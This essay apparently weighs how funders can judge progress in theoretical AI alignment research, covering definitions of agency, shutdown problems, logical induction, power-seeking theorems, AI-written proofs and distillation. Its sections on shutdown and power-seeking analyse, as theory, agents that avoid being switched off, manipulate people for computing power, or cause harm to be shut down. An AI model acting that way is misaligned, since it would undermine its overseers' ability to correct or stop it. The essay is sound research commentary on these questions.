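Kenton and colleagues listed seven earlier accounts of what an agent is, and the number has grown since. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and metrics, divides goal-directed behaviour alone into five components. It defines one of these, intentionality, in five parts that other researchers derived from American case law and philosophy. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) criticises the confusion and adds another set of requirements, including planning over several steps, which would exclude Kenton's mouse because it makes only one choice, between left and right.

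The number of definitions is poor evidence of progress or of its absence. A new definition is a sign of progress if it fixes a case that an older one got wrong and still handles the cases that the older one got right. By that standard, the work from Kenton to Everitt has a mixed record. MacDermott and colleagues fixed the arbitrary labels but brought back the problem of the rock. Everitt and colleagues separated effort from ability but gave up looking for unknown goals. At least each paper identified a specific fault in earlier work, so a funder can check what improved and what got worse, which nobody can do with a definition that only lists desirable features.

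Rival definitions can also reveal a disagreement about a clear case. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several versions of the off-button problem. The 2015 version by Soares and colleagues and a 2024 version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley both rule out an agent that tries to get itself shut down. Thorstad drops that condition because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. But Soares and colleagues had a good reason to include it, since an agent that wanted to be shut down might do harm on purpose so that someone would press the button. A good definition would permit an agent to encourage shutdown but forbid it to do harm to bring shutdown about, and neither wording does both.

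Mathematical results about how definitions relate are more useful than another definition. An equivalence result proves that two definitions pick out the same things. This is impressive when the definitions started from different ideas, as when Alan Turing's imaginary machines and Alonzo Church's system of symbols turned out to compute exactly the same functions. Otherwise, the second definition may just be a new name for the first. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, their causal diagrams can be converted into game theorists' diagrams and back without losing information. The result was useful because its assumptions showed when the older kind of safety analysis, like the one of the recommendation system, could be trusted.

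A separation result gives an example that meets one definition but not the other. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proposed a rival to corrigibility called shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

- Obedience. The agent always shuts down when the human asks.
- Vigilance. The agent makes sure that the human asks whenever, given what the human knows, letting it continue would be worse than shutting it down.
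- Caution. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Carey and Everitt proved that an agent meeting these conditions benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does, so the result is at least as good as always shutting down, which is harmless on average. However, their definition allows some manipulation, so an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the benefits outweighed the harm.

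Nayebi later showed, in a one-step version of the off-button problem, that an agent can meet the 2015 requirements that apply there and still do harm on average, and that another agent can be beneficial without meeting them. Together with Carey and Everitt's theorem, this implies that an agent can be corrigible in the 2015 sense without being shutdown instructable. It also shows that obedience doesn't guarantee benefit without vigilance and caution. Vigilance depends partly on the human, so the same agent could be shutdown instructable with one overseer but not with another.

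## When is a theorem evidence of progress?

In their work on shutdown, Carey and Everitt proved that an agent with three particular properties does people no harm on average. A reader can accept every step of the proof and still doubt that anyone could build such an agent, or recognise one. The theorems about debate have a similar limitation, since they guarantee a win only for an honest prover who has a stable argument.

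A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A funder also wants to know whether the assumptions describe the AI systems that matter and whether the conclusion would help anyone make those systems safer, neither of which a longer or cleverer proof would show.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for reasoners who haven't yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. As a mathematical truth, this follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even though a real reasoner would have to calculate it first.

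Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners who still have calculating to do. It works like a stock market:

1. Prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.
2. Proofs. A slow process publishes more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
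3. Traders. A trader is a computer program that sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It may take longer each day, but its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
4. Net worth. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every possible world that the published theorems don't yet rule out.
5. Exploitation. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

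A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no such trader can exploit.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share a day. It risks a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 50 cents every day afterwards. If a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1 whichever is true, without interpreting the statement. To prevent all such traders from exploiting the market, the prices have to reflect every pattern that any of them could use.

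Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce prices like this. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each one a budget to limit its losses, and combines them into a single large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader would make almost no profit.

Such prices always exist because traders must respond continuously to prices, without sudden jumps. Otherwise, a statement like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" would have no such price. Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, since it would then be true, and sell it at any other price. Because they must change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

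The case for calling this progress depends more on how much follows from one condition than on the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that a good reasoner of this kind might have, most of which earlier writers had proposed. They designed their algorithm to have two of these properties, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and ten more followed. For instance, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor comes to expect this of later runs long before anyone could finish them.

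A researcher who was making no progress could write a definition to satisfy two desired properties, but it would be unlikely to satisfy ten others it wasn't designed for. The theorems are therefore good evidence that the definition captures something about reasoning. It doesn't capture everything, and no definition could satisfy all 17 properties, because some of them contradict each other. The algorithm also lacks two properties that matter in practice: efficiency and the ability to choose which questions are worth thinking about.

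### Guarantees without a deadline

Most of Garrabrant and colleagues' results concern the long run. The price of each statement eventually settles, and the final prices form consistent probabilities, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. When an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high price on time, however long its proof is. But this starts only after a finite number of days, which could be enormous.

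There is no general way to calculate how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1 and stay there. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any distance from $1, a deadline after which the price would stay within that distance if the statement had a proof. The price of a statement without a proof eventually stays some distance below $1. With such a program, anyone could find out whether a statement has a proof by searching for one while watching for a price that was too low after the deadline. No program can decide this for every statement in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

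A logical inductor would also still meet the definition if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, because traders can make only a limited profit in that time.

An Open Philanthropy advisor had raised this sort of objection to *Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers that led to logical induction. The advisor noted that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be dangerous on a limited computing budget, because it might be certain of something it hadn't proved as long as more computing would eventually correct it. The advisor wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably, and gave an example from reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), where researchers had found that a popular algorithm was systematically too optimistic and then corrected it.

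Soares agreed that research of that kind was worth doing, but thought other machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it, so MIRI would add less there. When an external reviewer objected that algorithms which go through every possible proof quickly become too slow, he replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, but was starting from ideal reasoners that no computer could run and working towards ones that a computer could. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly called their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compared it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Practical machine learning widely uses the basic recipe of Solomonoff induction, which is to consult many experts, reward accuracy and penalise complexity.

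Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that others would build on logical induction. Economists and game theorists often assume that people or machines see every consequence of what they know, and the group expected that logical inductors could already replace these perfect reasoners. Soares wrote in September 2016 that progress on logical uncertainty had already produced some interesting but very early ideas in decision theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short paper by the same five people, restates the criterion and describes the properties that follow from it. Open Philanthropy made its larger grant that year after a glowing review of the theorem, not after a practical use of it. It would be better evidence of relevance to AI safety if someone replaced a perfect reasoner with a logical inductor and reached a different conclusion about whether a system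 was safe.

### The power-seeking theorems

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others have argued that a highly intelligent AI would probably seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals. Sceptics have replied that this attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. LTFF helped fund Alexander Turner, the lead author.

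Suppose a robot is at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to one room, and the right branch leads to a hallway with two rooms. The robot will stay forever in whichever room it enters, and it cares only about the reward there. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each room is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three rooms are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

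The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards this way. Take any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 9. There are six ways to assign them to the rooms, and in four of them the 9 is on the right. Turner and colleagues reason in the same way about much more complicated environments. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging it among the possible states. If at least as many rearrangements favour one option as favour the other, they say that optimal policies "tend" to choose the first option. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.)

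They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

Here R is the reward for being in the state, V is the most reward the agent could collect from there onwards (including R), and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible sets of rewards. Subtracting R leaves out a reward the agent gets whatever it does, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2, the average reward there, and the hallway has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. An optimal robot therefore tends to go where it has more power.

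Suppose the room on the left stands for being switched off. Being off is a single state that the robot can't leave, while staying on usually gives access to many others. If there were 999 rooms on the right, going right would be optimal with probability 99.9%. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads straight to a "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. If the agent's only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even if nobody designed the agent to avoid death.

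Optimal agents don't always tend to seek power as Turner and colleagues define it, so the result isn't true by definition. They gave a counterexample, which Turner repeated in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In a small environment, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first move is optimal only a third of the time. The informal argument had given no way to tell when gaining more power would usually be suboptimal, so the definition and the theorems improved on it.

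### From optimal policies to trained systems

An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Training doesn't give developers optimal policies, especially in complicated environments. It gives them a system whose learned behavior worked well enough during training, and that system may not aim to maximize reward. Theorems about optimal policies therefore don't directly predict what it will do.

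Turner and colleagues give an example in which it matters whether the agent is optimal. From one state, half of the possible actions lead to one final state and half to another. From a different state, the agent can reach three final states, but two of them require one exact action each out of 10^(10^10). Their definition gives the second state more power, because an optimal agent would know the right actions. An agent that learns by trying random actions would almost certainly never find them, so in practice it can do more from the first state. They offer an adjusted definition of power for agents that learn this way, but their main theorems are about optimal agents.

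The theorems also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. But developers choose rewards deliberately, and could give a high reward for shutting down on request. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The choice of states matters too, as it did for definitions of agency. Suppose the modeller in the robot example also records whether the robot was switched off in the morning, afternoon or evening. There are now three "off" states and still two rooms on the right. If the rewards of all five are independent, switching off is optimal with probability 3/5, although nothing about the robot has changed. A funder should therefore ask why the modeller distinguished some outcomes and grouped others together.

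Finally, an agent that keeps its options open may not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that power-seeking agents would gather resources at others' expense, but wrote that they didn't yet formally understand whether, when or why such agents would tend to take power from others. They wrote that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, which is a bold summary of a theorem about finite, fully observable environments. They were more careful elsewhere, warning that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

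How much the theorems should change a funder's mind depends on what the funder doubted. They are a good answer to someone who thinks that only a machine with human-like drives could have a reason to avoid shutdown. A funder who already rejected that view, but doubted that training produces systems that pursue reward so single-mindedly, has much less reason to change their mind. That funder would learn more from watching how trained models behave when someone tries to shut them down.

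### Is a harder proof a better sign?

Both results have simple central ideas, so a reviewer might be unimpressed. Logical induction requires that nobody can get rich by betting against the reasoner, and the simplest of the power-seeking theorems comes down to counting rearrangements. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its external reviewers how hard MIRI's results were to get, and Soares expected this question to count against the papers. He predicted that most reviewers would find the mathematics in *Inductive Coherence* correct but wouldn't be sure it was hard. He also expected that any advisor who thought the paper made little progress on MIRI's agenda would think so because the mathematics seemed easy or the solution obvious.

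Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, thought it was a mistake for reviewers to value difficulty. In an email that Soares published, Yudkowsky argued that a MIRI solution that looks hard marks "a place where we're flailing around". He thought researchers who don't understand a problem turn to complicated results because they can't find the simple idea. He expected the core of each technique eventually used in safe AI to take about three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would read the explanation and think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

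Yudkowsky used the example of causal models, which are diagrams of what causes what. The basic idea is simple, but Judea Pearl proved many difficult things about it. Yudkowsky thought that complicated results like these wouldn't carry over to real AI systems, and that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly and from the simpler properties of their solutions. He also counted utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for an off-button, as a lot of progress even though it completely failed, because anyone who had seen it would know about a problem they might otherwise have run into.

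One of the reviews partly supports Yudkowsky. An Open Philanthropy advisor found the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* more complicated than the standard approach seemed to require, and couldn't tell whether the result needed the extra complexity or MIRI's researchers didn't know the relevant literature well enough. A proof can look hard because its authors missed an easier one, so visible effort is a poor measure even of a theorem's difficulty.

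MIRI's papers also suggest that a theorem can be valuable without being difficult, since the two papers that led to logical induction had impressed hardly anyone. This is a very small sample, and nobody has shown that logical induction makes AI safer.

Although Yudkowsky set out his view before the reviews came in, it was convenient for an organisation whose proofs often looked easy. A funder who adopted his rule would have trouble telling deep simple ideas from shallow ones, since plenty of ideas that take three paragraphs to explain are worthless. A simple result deserves credit if it lets people see or do something they couldn't before. For example, the one condition behind logical induction turned out to imply ten other properties.

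Until recently, a hard proof was good evidence of a researcher's ability. Someone who could prove difficult theorems about delayed feedback could probably prove them about something more useful. This mattered to a fund deciding whether to pay a young researcher's living costs, even if the theorem was irrelevant to AI.

### When AI writes the proof

AI has made a theorem much weaker evidence of progress. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so most were general proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the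 most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

The proofs were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results took $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. The Alignment Project's smallest grant was £50,000.

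AI models can now produce difficult proofs, so a funder can no longer assume that a researcher who submits one has unusual mathematical skill. This includes alignment theory, where an OpenAI model has already refuted one of ARC's conjectures. The theorem may be just as useful as before, but the funder now has to judge the researcher mainly by the choice of what to prove. The funder can ask why the researcher chose these assumptions, whether they considered weaker ones, and what would change in practice if the theorem were true.

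Given the definition of a logical inductor, a current AI model might well have derived the ten properties. Deciding to represent beliefs as prices and to limit the traders to efficient programs would have been harder for it. In the power-seeking work, the comparable decisions were to define power as average success across many goals and to count rearrangements of rewards. Reviewers should spend most of their time on choices like these, including the ones that look wrong.

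A funder could use cheap, model-generated proofs to test a new formal definition before paying for a year of work on it. The applicant would supply the definition and a few theorems that ought to follow from it, and a model would try to prove them. The funder could also ask the model for a system that satisfies every assumption but behaves in a way the theorems were meant to exclude. If the model finds one, the researcher can revise the definition before building on it. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the definition is sound, because OpenAI's model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried.

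Checking proofs has become easier in one respect. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. But Lean verifies only the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed this. For a theorem in alignment, someone also has to compare the original problem with a real AI system.

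Someone also has to understand the result well enough to use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He expected some to become useful if mathematicians absorbed the new ideas in them, unless people were happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. If an alignment researcher submits a machine-written proof, a funder could ask which assumption the proof depends on most and what fails without it. A researcher who can't answer is unlikely to know whether the theorem applies to a real model.

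Older ideas can become more useful as proofs become easier to produce. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer comments on a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different.

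## Do explanations and claims of reduced confusion count?

Logical induction came with theorems and proofs, but MIRI valued it mostly as evidence that its researchers had become a little less confused. Nate Soares (2018), who was excited by that change, wrote that a few years earlier his group couldn't write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, and now it could.

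MIRI calls this kind of progress deconfusion. Soares defined it roughly as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". A researcher can achieve it without proving anything, for instance by explaining why a question makes no sense. It is hard for a funder to assess because most people who spend a year on a problem feel less confused at the end, including those who got it wrong.

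### What MIRI was aiming for

Soares's first example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 is 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were as confused about this as he was at ten. By twenty he could think about it clearly, despite being a worse mathematician than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since developed better concepts. In Cantor's theory, two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Adding eight items to an endless list doesn't change its size, and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, since removing endlessly many items from an endless list can leave none, eight or endlessly many. A student can learn this in an afternoon, so an understanding that one person worked hard to reach can spread to others.

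His other examples were of intuitions that later became teachable. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects but needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey the intuition behind them. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced those pages to three lines of mathematics. Archimedes could solve problems in calculus long before anyone could teach the subject.

Soares thought AI needed similar work. In 1998, he wrote, people who later became serious thinkers about AI risk still said things that now sound confused, such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could avoid those mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but much confusion remained. For example, the chess program Deep Blue considers only a chessboard, so it seems unlikely to take over the world however fast it runs. An AI that reasons about the real world might. Soares couldn't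 say exactly what "reasoning about the real world" meant, or why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count as being about the real world when a chessboard doesn't.

He worried that developers could build very capable AI by trial and error without answering such questions. Evolution produced human minds that way, and humans want ice cream and birth control rather than as many descendants as possible. Developers would need clearer concepts to aim a powerful system at a chosen task.

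The historical examples support MIRI less than they seem to. They are all successes, and each could be checked by something other than a feeling of clarity. Other people could repeat Faraday's experiments, and Archimedes got the right areas. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge MIRI's deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with little support from practical demonstrations. When Bensinger shared the statement on the forum LessWrong (*On MIRI's new research directions*, 2018), one reader wondered whether this view of history was itself confused about where such insights come from.

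Yudkowsky made a related claim before the 2016 review. In the email that Soares published, he wrote that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity", and gave the off-button as an example. People start by joking that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. Then someone realises that making an AI indifferent to the switch is an open problem. Next, someone solves it for an ideal machine with unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a solution that works with real machine learning. By this standard even Armstrong's failed proposal was progress, since people who had seen it fail would no longer treat the problem as a joke and wouldn't repeat the mistake.

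This is easier to check than a researcher's report of feeling less confused, because it predicts what readers will do.

### How an outsider could check

A funder could test whether people who read the work stop making a particular error. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) describes a suitable one. People who read a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers confidently expect AI systems trained by reward to "wirehead", meaning to seize control of their own reward signal. Demski's point is only that rewards can't rule out a system that wants to do this. A few questions would show whether a reader could distinguish that claim from a prediction that AI systems will wirehead.

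In a hypothetical test of this kind, a funder gives 40 computer science students ten off-button designs, six flawed and four sound, for toy worlds simple enough that specialists know which designs work. Half the students first read the new work, and the other half read an older account of the same length. If the first group finds 70% of the flaws, the second finds 40%, and both accept nearly all the sound designs, the new work has taught people something. If the first group also rejects the sound designs, those students have only learned to be suspicious. At three hours per student and $50 an hour, paying the students would cost $6,000.

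Nobody seems to have published a test like this for deconfusion work. Soares's comparison of 1998 with 2018 comes from his own impression of conversations, and even if he was right, the change may have come from different people joining the discussion. There is also some evidence of work creating a new error. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Alexander Turner's grants for LTFF, regretted the formal presentation of the power-seeking theorems because it had led people to overestimate how strong the results were. Habryka wrote in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues that Turner seemed to regret it too.

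Another sign of reduced confusion would be that people agree more often about cases they haven't seen before. The agreement would have to come from people outside the author's circle, since colleagues may have learned the same answers. The evidence isn't encouraging. A reader of the 2018 statement complained that MIRI used "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and changing the world to suit one's preferences. The reader thought these had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. Soares had admitted in the statement that he had to be careful to avoid talking nonsense when explaining "optimization".

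The best evidence of reduced confusion is that people can state some problems more exactly than before. A funder can check this by comparing an old document with a new one. To find the terms that need clarifying, Demski suggests that researchers play the builder and breaker game with a whole plan for safe AI and note which words keep stopping them from judging it. For Demski, these include "agent", "values" and "beliefs".

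Demski admires quantilizers, which turn the vague worry about "too much optimization" into a number. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take and picks at random from the best few percent, instead of taking the action with the highest score. Suppose a person would choose a catastrophic action one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would choose one at most one time in 10,000, because even if every catastrophic action is in the top 1%, they become only 100 times as likely. Someone who wants a safer system can pick from the top 10% instead. The guarantee depends on having a list of actions that resembles what people actually do, but critics can now challenge that assumption directly.

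Finally, people might reject a proposal they once accepted. The clearest case is Kenton and colleagues' work on agents, which overturned a conclusion about recommendation systems that one of them had published. But rejecting a proposal is progress only if it deserved rejection. One commenter told Demski that the game encourages researchers to assume speculative dangers until they are exploring a tiny, contorted set of solutions. The commenter's example was an AI that learns from human data and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. It might come to value diamonds or its own reward, and experiments could help show which. Demski answered that the builder can make this argument, so the fault would lie with people who treat every counterexample as decisive.

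None of these tests works on research that outsiders can't read. In the same 2018 statement, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, and acknowledged that this would make it harder for donors to judge whether its work was worth supporting. Its published papers didn't help much either. Soares apologised that those he had written for academic venues explained poorly what he had been confused about, and said their readers often badly misunderstood why MIRI did the research.

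### Does being less confused help?

Even a clear success on these tests wouldn't show that the newly clear concept matters for safety. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, tried to sort out why anyone thought MIRI's agent-design research would help, and found four arguments:

- Incidental utility. The work is of some use, whether or not other research is more useful.
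- Deconfusion. People who are less confused about agency will be better at avoiding, finding and fixing safety problems, and without this there is no hope of aligning advanced AI.
- Precise specification. A theory of rationality could be exact enough to build a safe agent from scratch.
- Prediction. A theory could be exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however people built it.

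Deconfusion is the easiest of the last three to achieve because it doesn't require a finished theory, but critics see that as its weakness. Rohin Shah argued that an imprecise theory is little help with alignment because it can't support the many steps between the theory and a working system. Richard Ngo replied that other work, including machine learning experiments, also makes people less confused, so agent theory may not be the best way to do it.

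Rice and Manheim also found that supporters of the research sometimes switched between arguments or left it unclear which one they were making. A funder should ask which argument an applicant is relying on, because an essay that clears up a confusion could fully deliver on the second and contribute almost nothing to the fourth. LTFF funded this survey, which was itself an attempt to make the debate less confused.

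LTFF also gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for work on a mathematical theory of learning agents, which Habryka classed as "Deconfusion Research". The grant covered half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka expected the work to expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works. But he had read little of the central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions online. That may have been a reasonable way to judge Kosoy, but it gave him little direct evidence that anyone had become less confused.

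### Paying people to explain

Habryka had heard that a podcast interview introduced Kosoy's agenda better than anything before it. The interview was a kind of distillation, a restatement of existing research that is clear enough for others to understand and use.

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, explained why a field might need more explanatory work. (Chris Olah was one of Open Philanthropy's advisors in the MIRI review.) An author writes an explanation once, but every reader has to work through it. More than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours. When authors don't explain their ideas clearly, the field builds up what Olah and Carter call research debt, and people find it harder to use each other's ideas. They thought distilling an idea well could take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, because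 it often means changing the idea as well as the wording. Many people wanted to do this work, but it offered no career path and didn't count as a real research contribution.

John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022) applied this to alignment. Wentworth had needed about two months to explain one of his own results after working out the rough mathematics, and still didn't think the explanation was very good. He proposed two jobs. An independent distiller would explain published work and the reasons for it, adding new examples. An adjunct distiller would work with a researcher or team and regularly write up their thinking.

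Funders have mostly paid small sums for distillation:

- Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a $25,000 grant towards a $125,000 prize fund. Distill, an online journal for clear explanations, expected each prize to be $10,000.
- A student group at UC Berkeley ran a distillation contest in 2022, inspired by Wentworth's essay. It gave 17 prizes of $250 to $2,500, worth $9,000 in total.
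- LTFF paid Daniel Filan $23,544 for 12 more episodes of AXRP, the podcast that interviewed Kosoy. This comes to just under $2,000 an episode, including editing and transcripts.
- *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* (2023) offered at least five people $2,500 a month for three months to write and edit answers for a website about AI risk, or at least $37,500 altogether.

Distillation is easier to judge than deconfusion because there is an original to compare it with, whereas with deconfusion there may be nobody who already knows the right answer. An expert can check that a distillation is accurate, and a newcomer can check that it is understandable. Both checks are necessary because even a very popular explanation can be inaccurate, and beginners may not be able to follow an accurate one. Wentworth argued that funders should find it unusually easy to recognise great explainers, because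 even people with less expertise can judge the results. The main danger is that readers wrongly think they have understood, and the remedy is to have them use the idea for something.

LTFF's Asya Bergal judged the podcast partly by listening to it. She thought Filan asked good questions, and that informal conversation could reveal a researcher's motives and confidence better than a paper. Two judges scored each entry in the Berkeley contest, and 19 of the 48 entries got above-average scores from both. If each judge had picked half the entries at random, about 12 would have been picked by both, which suggests that the judges agreed somewhat more than they would have by chance. But the judges all worked on alignment, and the entries were meant to help people who knew less about it.

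Good distillation has been hard to get with funding. Issa Rice's *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022) objected that almost nobody knows how to write good explanations reliably, so money and encouragement would mostly produce mediocre ones. Wentworth broadly agreed. A later reviewer of his essay thought some of the distillations that followed were great but many were "kinda meh", partly because beginners were writing them to learn. Distill (2021) had stopped taking new submissions the year before Wentworth's call. Its volunteer editors had often spent 50 or more hours on an early article, and several burned out. They concluded that authors lacked time and a rare mix of scientific and design skills, rather than somewhere to publish.

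### Bad agendas and cheap summaries

A clear explanation of a mistaken agenda may draw more people into it. Soares had a similar reason for not promoting MIRI's unfinished ideas, which he compared to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell came along. But hard-to-read work can also do harm, because newcomers who want to join the field study it anyway and critics can't follow it well enough to correct it. A funder can reduce the risk by hiring a distiller from outside the agenda and asking for its weakest assumption and the best objections to it. An explanation may be worth more if it leads readers to abandon an agenda than if it recruits them.

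The other objection is that language models can now summarise a paper for almost nothing. Commenters on *At what point can large language models start to do distillation* were already discussing this in 2022. A competent summary is therefore much weaker evidence of its author's understanding than it was when Wentworth suggested showing sample distillations to funders. It also makes little sense to pay someone for three months to write summaries that a model could draft in an hour. A funder might still pay a person to test drafts on readers and revise the passages they misunderstand, whether a person or a model wrote the drafts.

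Models also have trouble explaining what nobody has written down. Olah and Carter noted that some researchers have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one. If a paper leaves out what confused its author, as Soares said his did, a model that reads it has to infer it, while an interviewer or an adjunct distiller can ask the author.

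## Can a conceptual theory be tested by its predictions?

People who have become less confused about something should be able to predict things about it that others can't. This gives conceptual research a test that doesn't depend on anyone's feeling of clarity. But a successful prediction is informative only if it meets four conditions:

- It follows from the theory, so a failure would count against the theory.
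- Somebody stated it before seeing the result.
- It could have failed.
- Rival accounts don't predict the same thing just as confidently.

The fourth condition is that the result must be much more likely under one theory than under its rival. If it has a 90% chance under one theory and an 85% chance under the other, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so even a striking result barely favours the first theory.

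### A fractal inside a neural network

Computational mechanics is a mathematical theory of how well anyone can predict a process and what they must keep track of to do it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues used it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) to predict what happens inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer learns by guessing the next token in a sequence. In these experiments, each token was a single letter or digit.

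Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who arrives partway through must infer where the machine is in its cycle. The probabilities the observer assigns to the possible positions are called a belief state. After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing "10", the observer considers two positions equally likely. The next digit has a 50% chance of being a 1 after either sequence, but the digit after that is certain to be a 0 if the observer saw "01" and has a 75% chance of being a 1 if the observer saw "10". According to the theory, a network that predicts well must distinguish these two belief states, even though it is trained only to predict the next digit.

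The observer updates a belief state by Bayes' rule:

new belief = ηT / (ηT**1**)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. T is a table for the token that just appeared. It gives the chance of printing that token while moving from each hidden state to each other one. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states that outputs the letters A, B and C. A belief state gives a probability for each hidden state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The possible belief states for Mess3 form an intricate fractal in this triangle. Shai and his collaborators chose Mess3 because such a shape was unlikely to turn up by accident.

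They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3's output. The network's residual stream consists of 64 numbers at each position in a sequence, which it carries from layer to layer. They used linear regression to look for a plane in this 64-dimensional space that matched the correct belief states. They found the fractal there, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical error was roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

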